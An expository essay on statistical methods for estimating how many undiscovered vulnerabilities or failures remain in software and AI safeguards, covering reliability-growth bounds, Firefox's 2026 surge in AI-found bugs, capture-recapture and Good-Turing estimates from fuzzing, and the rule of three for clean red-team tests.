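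*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the number is in practice unlimited and that organisations should focus on patching quickly and building systems that withstand attacks. The argument rests on a theorem that no general procedure can decide how every program will behave. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone can list all the vulnerabilities in a large system, but it doesn't show that a particular program has infinitely many, especially if one counts by fixes, because a finite program has only so many places to fix. Still, if thousands of vulnerabilities remain and people find a few dozen a year, knowing that the total is finite is of little practical use.

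### Faults that almost never surface

Even with constant effort, a discovery curve contains little information about the rarest faults. In a 1984 study of IBM software, Adams found that a few faults cause most failures, while about a third are so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ten years of testing would have a 0.2% chance of finding any one of these rare faults. A program with a thousand of them would produce, on average, only two more finds than a program with none, too small a difference to distinguish the programs reliably by their discovery curves.

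Later work suggests that this wide spread is common. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research in which the failure rates of faults follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. Rates can then easily differ by factors of thousands.

Rare faults may do little harm in ordinary use, but a very low failure rate is hard to demonstrate. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the rates required of the most demanding systems. If all we know about a program is that it has run for a thousand hours without failing, there is roughly an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failing. Engineers would need over 100,000 years of failure-free running to have even that much confidence that a system will last a billion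 hours without failing, a target of the kind set for aircraft controls.

Fixing faults as they are found does not avoid the problem. In the logarithmic model, the rate of new failures late in testing is close to K/t, where K is a constant and t is the total testing time, so reducing the rate a thousandfold takes about a thousand times as much testing in total. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of such low failure rates need other evidence, for example from the system's design.

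### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found a way to limit the failure rate without choosing a curve. Suppose a fault makes a program fail at rate λ, and programmers remove it perfectly the first time it does. The chance that it stays hidden through a test of length T is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after the test is therefore

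λ × e^(−λT).

This is small for a common fault, which the test almost certainly reveals, and also for a very rare one, which seldom causes trouble. Setting the derivative, (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), to zero shows that the worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/T. A fault with that rate would show up about once in the length of the test. Its expected contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

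N/(eT).

If a model starts with 100 failures and the lab tests it with 10 million conversations typical of ordinary use, the bound is 100 / (2.718 × 10,000,000), or 3.7 incidents per million conversations. The 100 obscure failures in the earlier example, each with a one in ten million chance of being triggered, are the worst case. The test would reduce the incidents they cause from 10 a day to an expected 3.7.

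The bound applies to the average, so an unlucky lab could exceed it. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extended the theory to the chance of no failures in a further period. If that period is as long as the test, the probability that a given fault stays hidden during the test and then causes a failure is e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−λT)), which is never more than 1/4. With N independent faults, the chance of no failures in the second period is therefore at least 0.75^N, which is 75% for one fault, 24% for five and 6% for ten.

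The bound still needs a value for N, the number of failures at the start. A lab might estimate N by comparing which failures different teams find, or by planting faults and counting how many are found. The bound is proportional to N, so if the teams share blind spots and N is really three times the estimate, the true bound is also three times as high. But an error in N matters less here than in an estimate of failures left, because the lab can offset it with more testing.

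The theory also assumes an unchanged operational profile, meaning that real use triggers each fault as often as the test did. If real use can trigger a fault k times as often, the fault's worst contribution becomes k/(eT), and the whole bound grows by up to a factor of k. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo) shows how to adjust a related bound when the test differs from real use. For accidental failures, a lab could estimate the difference from its traffic. But an attacker who has found a hole will use it repeatedly, so k could be in the millions and the bound would be useless.

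### Fitting a curve to an AI lab's failures

Nobody seems to have published a reliability growth curve for the safeguards of a large AI model, even in 2025 and 2026. The data would be awkward to fit because retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere at once. OpenBSD changed slowly, and at least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter examined was unchanged from version 2.3. If testers find 40 failures in one AI model and 10 in its successor, the new model may be safer, or the testers' old methods may simply have stopped working.

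A lab could start a new curve for each model, but it would have to find enough failures before the next release. The decline in newly found OpenBSD holes took six years to become statistically significant. Automated search might find as many failures in days, but a hundred variants of one weakness would count as only one or two independent finds.

Most growth models also assume that a fix removes one failure and adds none, but training an AI model out of one bad behaviour may introduce another. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fix can also expose failures that were already there. In an AI system, a faulty filter that blocks harmless requests could hide failures in how the model would answer them. The rate of discovery may then rise after a repair, even though the system as a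 whole has improved.

Variation in effort is easier to deal with. A lab can record how many tests each finder ran and use that number in place of calendar time. *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues) proposes models that include testers' different activities, which older models leave out. An AI finder can also repeat the same search with the same budget every week, which volunteers looking at OpenBSD could not do. The resulting curve would estimate how many failures that finder can still find, but would not include those that only a different finder or a determined attacker would discover.

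Growth curves probably suit a lab's internal lapses better than its models' refusals. Access rules, logging and filter settings are ordinary software, which engineers change piece by piece. A lab can often find out when a wrong setting first appeared, so it could follow Ozment and Schechter in fitting a curve only to lapses that already existed on a chosen date. Before relying on the result, the lab should fit the curve to the first half of its record and check how many later finds fall within the predicted range.

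## Firefox in 2026 and what new finders did to the count

A forecast fitted to the first half of a record will usually fail in the second half if much better finders arrive in between. This happened with Mozilla's web browser Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the number of security bugs whose fixes shipped each month:

| Period | Security fixes a month |
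|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in April 2026, more than in all of 2025, when it fixed at most about 360. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 of the April bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of these were also found by Mythos but fixed in other releases, about a third were found by other AI models, and about a third by other techniques such as fuzzing. In total, Mozilla's AI search found about 345 of the 423 bugs, and its other techniques found fewer than 40.

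Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary user behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger them. An attacker would usually still need to combine several such bugs, because Firefox has layers of defence.

### What the 2025 figures would have predicted

Suppose monthly fixes held steady at about 25 throughout 2025. A linear forecast for April 2026 would then be about 25, and chance would typically move the count by about 5. The actual count was almost 400 above the forecast. A forecaster who waited for the February and March figures might have predicted 65, still too low by a factor of six. By then AI models had already begun to affect the count. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks.

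The 2025 figures gave almost no information about how many bugs were left. If Mozilla had fixed 160 bugs in the first half of the year and 140 in the second, an exponential growth curve would put the total at 1,280. With 150 in each half, the curve has no finite total, and the difference between the two splits could easily be due to chance. A flat year was therefore compatible with thousands of remaining bugs. It also made the rate of discovery look predictable, but the rate then rose about seventeenfold.

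More data from the same finders would not have prevented this error, because they had very little chance of catching many of the new bugs. Mozilla's published examples include a 15-year-old bug that depends on rare conditions in distant parts of the browser, a 20-year-old bug in code for transforming documents, and a table-handling bug that fuzzers had missed for years. Many others were sandbox escapes, which let an attacker break out of the restricted process that displays a website. Mozilla says fuzzing is notoriously bad at finding these. Expert researchers can find them by reading the source code, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes that work as slow and limited by scarce expertise.

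These examples don't show how many of the 271 bugs were old or hard to find. Mozilla published only a dozen reports and calls its selection somewhat arbitrary. Age by itself is also weak evidence that a bug was hard to find, since a bug with a 1% chance of discovery each month would survive 15 years about one time in six. AI also found some bugs of the kind that fuzzing finds. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities*, these were among 90 bugs that Opus 4.6 found besides the 22 vulnerabilities, along with logic errors that fuzzers had not caught.

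Hard bugs make any overlap estimate too low, and very hard bugs barely affect it until a new finder can catch them. Suppose a browser has 100 easy bugs and 1,000 hard ones. Two old finders each catch an easy bug half the time and a hard bug one time in a thousand. The two-finder formula then estimates a total of 104 bugs instead of 1,100. Even with ten such finders, Chao's estimate would be only about 122. A new finder that catches 40% of the hard bugs would then add about 400 to the list.

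### Estimating a total from a falling catch

Another method needs only one finder, who searches twice and removes whatever the first search found. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches n1 frogs in a hunt of fixed length, takes them away, waits a week and catches n2 more in a second hunt of the same length. If each hunt catches the same share p of the frogs present, then

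n1 = p × N and n2 = p × (N − n1).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives n2/n1 = 1 − p, so p = (n1 − n2)/n1. Since N = n1/p,

N = n1² / (n1 − n2).

If two equal searches are made in turn, and the first search's finds are removed before the second, the estimated total is the square of the first count divided by the drop from the first count to the second. In Geer's example, hunters catch 78 frogs and then 57, which gives a total of about 290. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the security company HackerOne, use two teams that test the same software. The first team finds 80 vulnerabilities, and the second finds 60 more after those are removed. The estimated total is 80² / (80 − 60) = 320, which leaves 180 undiscovered. An exponential growth curve gives the same formula for the finds in two equal halves of a record.

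The estimate is imprecise because it depends on the difference between two counts that both vary by chance. Its approximate variance is n1² × n2² × (n1 + n2) / (n1 − n2)⁴, which gives a standard error of 142 for the two teams. The total could plausibly be anywhere from the 140 already found to about 600.

This estimate has the same blind spot as the two-finder formula. The second team found 20 fewer vulnerabilities because the first had already removed about 20 that the second would otherwise have found. Those 20 are the expected overlap between two equally good searches, so the two-finder formula gives the same answer, 80 × 80 / 20 = 320. In the made-up browser, the first search would find 51 bugs and the second 26, so the removal estimate would again be 104.

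Two of Geer's conditions are that the population must stay roughly the same apart from the removals, and that hunts of equal length must catch an equal fraction of it. Firefox in 2026 met neither. The code changed with each release. Mozilla's engineers first watched the AI search in a terminal, then ran it on many virtual machines at once, each looking for bugs in a particular file. They also improved their tools and moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In addition, the monthly figures count fixes when they ship, so bugs that the model found over several weeks could all appear in one month.

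The formula gives a total of minus 12 bugs when applied to 65 fixes in March and 423 in April. A negative total is obviously wrong, but a drop in effort can produce a wrong total that looks plausible. The same can happen with a growth curve.

Mozilla could come closer to meeting the conditions by running one model twice on a frozen version of Firefox, with the same tools and budget, and counting only the bugs in the second run that the first had missed. But because AI reviewers often find the same bugs again, the second run might turn up few new ones and make the search look nearly complete even if it wasn't.

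### The record after April

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026, and that it had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. By comparison, Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity vulnerabilities in all of 2025, judging by the fact that Opus 4.6's 14 high-severity finds were almost a fifth of that total. The comparison is rough because the 2025 total may count some groups of bugs as one.

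OpenAI also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The two-finder formula needs the overlap between GPT-6 Cyber and earlier finders, which is the number of known bugs the model found without help. These 30 issues don't give that number because they leave out any known bugs the model found whose severity it did not change. And if someone gave the model the 30 issues to reassess, they aren't evidence that it could have found them.

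Mozilla used to group many bugs found by its own staff under a single CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Three such entries for Firefox 150 covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), an advisory from October, says that each bug now gets its own CVE. With this change, those three entries would have been 316 for the same software. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, say that Mozilla made the change in anticipation of a possible new rule on numbering. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies do not have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they find themselves.

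Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 CVEs. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 as high severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. Firefox 160 followed two weeks later with 99, according to 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026). Together, the two releases list about ten times as many bugs as Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025. This comparison is fairer than most because both figures count individual bugs.

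For these two releases, the removal formula estimates 167² / 68, or 410 bugs in total, of which 144 would remain. That answer is believable but no more trustworthy than the minus 12, because nothing suggests that the two releases followed equal searches. Firefox 159 may have fixed more bugs simply because a batch of outside reports was ready. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists two CVEs for 160.0.1, a small update released a week after Firefox 160. Applying the formula to 99 and 2 would give an estimate of zero remaining bugs.

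### Dense, or finite and running out

Security researchers have long disagreed about what such a record means. In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. Fixing one is a real improvement to a program that has six, but achieves almost nothing in a program that has six thousand. As Spring recounts, Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for someone to corner the market in them, while Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones would still help a lot. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argued that vulnerabilities are sparse in a program that researchers have searched thoroughly, but that the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast.

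The Firefox record is a problem for this third position, because Firefox was one of the most thoroughly searched programs in the world. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* concludes that frontier AI models have confirmed that vulnerabilities are dense. Aggarwal and Singh agree that vulnerabilities were probably always dense, and that older methods found only a small share of them. In their made-up example, an AI system finds 800 vulnerabilities in its first pass and 720 in its second, for an estimated total of 8,000. Because the numbers are invented, the estimate is not evidence about any real program.

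Mozilla draws the opposite lesson in *The zero-days are numbered*, which argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its main reason is that Mythos Preview had found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Firefox is modular and people designed it to be understandable, so Mozilla doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. This is some reason to expect a limit, but an estimate based on the bugs experts did find would still almost entirely miss those they could have found but didn't in 15 years. Mozilla also concedes that AI-written code could make programs harder to understand, and that bugs could then become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

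Mozilla later wrote of the work, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox." The stock of bugs could still be finite, but whether it is small enough for that to matter depends on how quickly finders can reduce it. Suppose Firefox had 3,000 bugs in 2025 and gained no new ones. Removing them would take ten years at 25 fixes a month, but about seven months at 423 a month. With the new finders, bugs that had seemed dense would have seemed sparse. In practice the rate would slow as the easier bugs disappeared.

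Geer suggested settling the question by watching the rate of patches over time. If it stayed at "a relatively constant hum", vulnerabilities might be too dense for patching to reduce them noticeably. The flat 2025 figures fit this pattern, but they would also fit a small stock of bugs if programmers added about 25 a month and finders removed as many. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when each bug entered the code, which Ozment and Schechter determined for OpenBSD.

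OpenAI's 81 finds would be much more informative if the bugs were dated in the same way. If most of them were already in Firefox 150, Mozilla's search missed dozens of high-severity bugs beyond the 180 it announced. That would be evidence of a larger stock of undetected bugs, or at least show that the two companies' models miss different bugs. If programmers added most of the 81 after April, the finds would be weak evidence of how thorough the earlier search was, and the rate at which programmers add new bugs would be the more pressing problem.

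Counting individual bugs also misses fixes that remove a whole class of them. Researchers had sometimes escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared objects in its most privileged process. Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried such tampering many times and failed. Measures like this can make a program safer even if it has too many bugs to fix one by one.

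An estimate from overlap or from a falling catch therefore covers only what finders of a certain kind can catch with a certain amount of effort. A lab that publishes one should name the finders, the version they searched and the effort they spent. When a much better finder becomes available, the lab can test the old estimate by running it on the old version. Suppose earlier finders found 200 bugs in an old version of a browser, and a new AI model reports 900 bugs in that version, including 160 of the 200. The two-finder formula then gives 200 × 900 / 160, or 1,125 bugs. If the model finds only 60 of the 200, the estimate rises to 3,000, and the lab also learns that its older finders catch bugs the new one misses. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the published fixes, which would make the estimate too low.

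## Fuzzing and the chance that the next test finds something new

Estimating from overlap requires two or more searches of the same version. A lab can estimate the unseen probability, the chance that the next test finds something new, from a single search, as long as the search consists of many random tests and the lab records what each one showed. Researchers have developed this method furthest for fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs.

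In *STADS*, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme compares fuzzing to a survey of rainforest insects. Each test input corresponds to a trapped insect, and each distinct program behaviour to a species. Fuzzers can collect much larger samples. In one survey he cites, 102 researchers took 66 person-years to collect 129,494 insects, spiders and similar animals, while a fuzzer can run a million tests in a few minutes.

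Crashes alone are usually too rare to base an estimate on, so Böhme counted paths, the different routes that inputs take through the code. A species is a combination of a path and whether the program crashed. If no test has crashed the program yet, any crash would belong to a new species, so the chance that the next test finds a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a crashing bug.

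### What singletons reveal

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the standard estimate of this chance while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. To see why it works, imagine running n + 1 tests and shuffling their order. The last test shows something new exactly when no other test shows the same thing, which means that it shows a singleton. Every test is equally likely to come last, so the chance is the number of singletons divided by n + 1. A lab has run only n tests, but when n is large the difference hardly matters. Writing f1 for the number of singletons, the Good-Turing estimate is

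unseen probability ≈ f1/n.

Suppose a lab runs n = 10,000 random tests of a safeguard, most of which show no failure. It finds f1 = 40 failures exactly once and f2 = 16 exactly twice. The chance that the next test finds a new failure is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so the lab can expect one after about 250 more tests. The standard error is roughly √(f1 + 2 × f2)/n, or 0.085%, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%.

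From the same counts, Chao's lower bound on the number of failures still unseen is f1² / (2 × f2) = 40² / (2 × 16) = 50. The formula can be derived by assuming that all the rare failures are equally hard to trigger and that each turns up λ times on average in 10,000 tests. The numbers found zero times, once and twice are then in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The ratio of failures found twice to those found once, 16/40, should therefore equal λ/2, so λ is 0.8 and the number found zero times is 40/0.8 = 50. Unequal difficulty can only raise the expected number unseen. The bound itself has a standard error of about 21.

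### Why the probability is easier to estimate than the count

Fifty unseen failures, each with a 0.008% chance per test, would account for the 0.4%. Suppose there were also a million more failures, each with a chance of one in a trillion. The lab's 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of triggering any of them, so its data would almost certainly look the same. The unseen probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.4001%, but the number of unseen failures would rise from 50 to 1,000,050. Very rare failures barely affect the probability because each one adds only its own chance of occurring.

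This is why the Good-Turing estimate has a guarantee that no estimate of the count can match. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that after n tests, its worst mean squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, however many classes there are and however rare they are. For 10,000 tests, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

The guarantee is weak when the true probability is small, since 0.8 percentage points is twice the lab's estimate of 0.4%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that nobody can estimate the unseen probability consistently without some assumption about the rarest classes. Bias is a smaller problem. In the example, f1/n is too high by only about 0.00003 percentage points on average, so lower-bias estimators such as those in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) would make no practical difference.

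### How the estimates did in fuzzing campaigns

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. By the end it had found 5,392 paths and almost stopped finding new ones. These are the estimates after 12 and 24 hours:

| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Found once | 447 | 95 |
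| Found twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance of a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Chao's estimate of paths left | 1,427 | 107 |
| Paths found in the rest of the week | 448 | about 300 |

Chao's formula overestimated the number of paths by a factor of about three after 12 hours and underestimated it by about the same factor after 24. The formula gives a lower bound, so an underestimate is expected but an overestimate is not. The estimated probability that the next test finds a new path was more accurate. After 24 hours it implied one new path every 1.3 million tests, and over the next six days the fuzzer found one every 2.8 million on average. Some slowing is natural as paths run out. The alternative of using the time since the last new path is much worse, because that time can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

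*STADS* also reports ten runs of 100 hours on each of six programs. Nobody knew the true total for any program, so Böhme used Chao's estimate at 100 hours in its place. Earlier estimates came within 10% of that figure after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. They were bound to approach it as the runs went on, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

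The two slower programs show how these estimates can go wrong. For the cryptography library OpenSSL, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93% after 48 hours to 89% after 100 hours, even though the fuzzer had found more paths. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the estimate after 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but when Böhme continued those runs to 800 hours, they found an average of 10,846.

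Böhme checked estimates of the unseen probability only by comparing runs on the same program. The estimates agreed to within a factor of ten, but ten runs of the same fuzzer can give similar estimates that are all wrong.

### Fuzzers that learn from what they find

The estimates assume that the chance of triggering each behaviour stays the same throughout the search. AFL violates this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, AFL saves it as a seed and generates further inputs by changing it slightly, which raises the chance of triggering nearby behaviours. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

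Suppose the last of the lab's 10,000 tests reveals a trick that opens up a new area, and one in 20 later tests finds something new. After 200 more tests, the lab has about 10 new singletons, and the estimate is 50/10,200, or 0.5%. The true figure is about 5%. The estimate is ten times too low because nearly all the tests in it came before the discovery.

This happens in real programs. Many file formats begin with a fixed identifier, and a fuzzer that has not guessed it cannot reach most of the code. Böhme compares such code to Madagascar, which has many species that a survey of other rainforests would never find. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, but six hours later it was 4,944. A forecast made after ten minutes was that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of program statements by the fifteenth minute, but it covered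 83.3%.

Böhme expected the bias to fade as new finds became rarer. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" understate the risk for fuzzers that learn. They also found that an engineer might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the risk actually fell to the estimated level.

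Human testers who try to break an AI model's safeguards learn in the same way, since someone who finds a hole will usually try variations on it. They may also stop repeating an attack once they have reported it, which creates the opposite error. Some testing tools work through a program systematically and take a new path with every test, so every path is a singleton and f1/n is always 100%, even when few paths are left. Böhme says the method does not apply to such tools.

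### Corrections up to 2026

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz proposed two corrections. The reset estimator uses only the singletons from tests since the fuzzer last saved a seed. The mean-local estimator calculates f1/n separately for each seed and averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues tried to predict how fast a fuzzer would be finding new code at a later time.

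*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses a different problem: when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, one test can reveal many new pieces at once. In the paper's example, the hundredth test of a program enters a long untouched stretch of code, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, a method adapted from a study of Chinese poetry, in which certain characters tend to appear together. Three of the hundred tests contain a singleton, so the estimate is 3%. A lab would need the same correction if one conversation with a model can expose several failures.

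They tried both formulas on eight programs, using a fuzzer with its learning switched off. To find the true probability, they ran the same number of tests again and counted how many reached new code. The standard estimate's average error was larger than the true value for seven of the eight programs, and up to 16 times as large. The new formula's error was about a fifth as big at the median. For the database software SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The new formula's estimate fell that low after 7 minutes, and the standard formula's after nearly 6 hours.

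Both formulas greatly overestimated the chance of finding an actual bug. In four programs with known bugs, the standard estimate was between 124 and 3,557 times too high on average, and the new one between 38 and 348 times. Most newly reached code contains no bug, so the chance of reaching new code is a safe upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, but it can be far too cautious to act on.

No estimator was accurate when the fuzzer's learning was switched on. The reset estimator was at least 100 times too low for every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. The mean-local estimator was about 70 times too high on average, and Lee and Böhme's improved version was about 33 times too high. Overestimates waste testing time, which is better than false reassurance, but none of these estimators would help a lab decide whether its unseen probability is 0.4% or 4%.

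Other researchers have suggested that the trouble passes once a fuzzer has seen as many behaviours twice as it has seen once. They argue that the number of singletons should then be at least the number of behaviours still unseen. This is true if all behaviours are equally likely, but it fails if there are, say, a million unseen failures that each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing. In February, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test the suggestion, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They will compare fuzzers that learn and fuzzers that don't, and will also use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) had proposed. In the lab's example, there are 40 singletons and 16 failures seen twice,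 so the search is well short of the point where the two numbers are equal.

### An objection from 2023

Spring considers someone who has run a fuzzer for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability and wants to know how many remain. Ecologists can answer such questions for fish in a lake, but Spring argues that their statistics do not work for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because the samples are not statistically independent.

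Spring's point about independence concerns the two-finder formula. It applies less to the Good-Turing estimate, which does not compare what two finders caught. A fuzzer that doesn't learn also draws each input at random from the same distribution, so its tests are independent by design. But most people use fuzzers that learn, and for those Spring is right. The errors that Lee and Böhme measured show how much the lack of independence matters.

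A fuzzer can avoid having to tell vulnerabilities apart by counting paths, which software identifies automatically. Path counts can give an upper limit on risk but not a count of vulnerabilities. Biologists have trouble with identification too. Böhme cites a study in which experts shown two pictures of bumblebees correctly judged whether they were the same species only 60% of the time.

Deduplication errors distort the estimated number of unseen failures far more than the probability that the next test finds one. Suppose the lab fails to match the two reports for 10 of its 16 twice-seen failures, leaving it with 60 singletons and 6 failures seen twice. The probability rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, but Chao's bound on the number rises from 50 to 300. If the lab instead wrongly merges ten pairs of singletons, the probability falls to 0.2% and the bound to about 8. A lab that is unsure of its matching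 could still find the probability somewhat useful, but a bound anywhere between 8 and 300 would help little.

### Reports from users

A fuzzer's f1/n applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may look nothing like real use. In July 2026 Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed applying the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release. Each report counts as one draw from the population of users, and a defect that many people meet produces many reports. The share of reports that describe a defect nobody else reported then estimates the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. The developer doesn't need a separate operational profile, because the users supply it.

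The paper calls this share a conservative upper bound. Its argument is that the formula treats every singleton as a sign of unseen defects, although some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to turn up once. The estimate is therefore at least as high as the true value on average. A single estimate can easily be too low. The paper's own simulation has 20 equally common bugs:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | How often the estimate reached the true value |
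|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 reports, the estimate was too low almost half the time. For these 20 bugs, a single estimate is typically off by about 15 percentage points, so a developer who wanted 95% confidence would have to add about 25 points to it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that formulas for such a margin exist, but their simulation doesn't use one.

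The 89% for 100 reports is less reassuring than it looks, because in about 89% of those samples all 20 bugs had turned up, so the true value was zero and any estimate would have reached it. In the remaining samples, at least one bug was still unseen and the true value was at least 5%. The estimate would have needed at least five singletons to reach that, but the average number was 0.6, so it fell short in nearly every sample where a bug was left to find.

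The estimate also depends on what n counts. In the simulation, every user meets exactly one defect. Suppose instead that 10,000 people try a program, 200 of them meet and report a defect, and 20 defects are each reported exactly once. If n counts only the reports, the estimate is 20/200, or 10%, which is the chance that the next report describes a new defect. The chance that the next user meets a new defect is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. To estimate that, the developer has to know how many people used the program without meeting a defect.

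The method needs automatic records of every encounter with a defect, such as crash data, because most people don't report the problems they meet. Public bug lists also usually have one entry per defect, so nearly everything on them is a singleton. The formula counts a crash and a cosmetic flaw equally and assumes users behave independently. An estimate is valid only for the version people used, because a fix can expose defects that the old reports don't cover. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated data, so nobody yet knows how it performs on a real product.

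### Whose next test it is

The estimated chance that the next test finds a new failure applies only to tests from the same source as the sample. Suppose an AI lab checks 10 million ordinary conversations and finds 20 failures that each appear exactly once. The chance that the next ordinary conversation shows a new failure is about two in a million. The lab also has people attack the model 500 times and finds 30 failures that each appear exactly once, so the chance that the next attack shows a new failure is about 6%. Both figures can be right because they describe different kinds of test. If the lab pools the samples, it gets 50 such failures in 10,000,500 tests, or about five in a million, which hides the much higher chance for attacks.

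A figure from ordinary users is therefore almost no guide to the risk from attackers. Even the 6% applies only to attackers who resemble the lab's testers. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme limits the corresponding estimate for fuzzing to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no better than the tester's. Real attackers also learn from each success, so the 6% could be too low for the same reason that standard estimates are too low for AFL.

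Ordinary traffic is a better sample for internal lapses. A lab could pick conversations at random and check whether the filter ran and the log entry exists. But the sample has to include every channel. Anthropic's missing filter affected conversations with contractors, and a sample from the public service alone, however large, would have contained none of them.

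## Tests that find no failure and forecasts of rare ones

If a lab runs random tests and finds no failures, it has no singletons, so the Good-Turing formula puts the unseen probability at zero. 520 clean tests are too few to justify that estimate. (520 is the number of harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection that many researchers use to test AI models.) But the lab can calculate the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of 520 clean results.

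### The rule of three

Suppose each test shows a failure with probability p, independently of the others. All n tests then come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests find no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 tests without a failure, the limit is 3/520, or 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%. For 99% confidence, replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives a limit of 0.9%.

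At a million conversations a day, a limit of 0.57% still allows up to 5,700 failures daily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calculates how often a flawed model would pass every test by luck. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 tests 59% of the time, and one that fails on 0.01% would pass them all 95% of the time.

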